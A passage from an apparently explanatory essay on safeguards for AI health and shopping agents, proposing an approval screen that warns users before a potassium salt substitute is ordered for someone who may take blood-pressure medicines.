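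The pilot tests one agent with a narrow task, so it can't show whether the same approach would suit a chain of agents. Its safeguards end with the prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets Nolla share a patient's data with other parties the patient chooses, but nobody in the pilot checks what another company's agent does with that data. This could matter if Nolla later added tablets such as spironolactone, which dermatologists sometimes prescribe for acne and which raises potassium.

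### An approval screen for the salt order

The cart check in the cost example improved when it included the original condition, but for the salt order, the condition alone might not be enough. Many people who take lisinopril don't know that it raises potassium, so they could read "unless you take medicines that raise potassium" and conclude that it doesn't apply to them. A more useful screen would show them something they can recognise.

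| What the user needs to know | What the screen could show |
|---|---|
| What the product is | "Salt substitute. Main ingredient: potassium chloride." |
| How long the order lasts | "One packet now, then one every month until you cancel." |
| Where the idea came from | "Your health assistant suggested it on 3 March, to cut down on sodium." |
| The original condition | "Unless you take medicines that raise potassium." |
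| What the agents don't know | "No medication list is connected." |
| What to decide | "Does anyone who will eat this have kidney disease or take lisinopril, losartan, spironolactone or another medicine for blood pressure or the heart?" |

The user could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". Only "no" would let the salt substitute purchase go ahead. Either of the other answers would remove it from the order and bring up a suggestion to ask a pharmacist. The rest of the groceries would still arrive, so a user who isn't sure would have no reason to guess to get dinner delivered.

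The screen should quote the condition from the health assistant's message, because a new summary could drop it again. The list of medicines could come from a drug database, which any shop or agent can consult without seeing the user's records. If the grocery agent has only the recipes, the screen should show the reason for the ingredient as unknown, and the ingredient alone should still trigger the question.

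The other items in the basket need no such explanation, and adding one to the coffee and rice would only bring back approval fatigue.

The question should also reach the right person. The advice was for the user with high blood pressure, but someone else may do the shopping, and other people may eat the food. Asking about "anyone who will eat this" at least prompts the shopper to check with them.

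A company could test whether the screen works by adding a known unsuitable product to some test baskets, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. It could show half the testers the ordinary cart and half the fuller screen, then compare how many in each group stopped the order. It should also count how many people reject a suitable product, since a screen that scares everyone off salt substitutes would deprive some people of a useful way to cut sodium.

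The agent shouldn't treat a single "no" as approval for a year of deliveries. The health assistant suggested the product for one week, so the first approval should cover one packet. Before ordering the next one, the agent could ask, "Has anyone started a new medicine since 3 March?"
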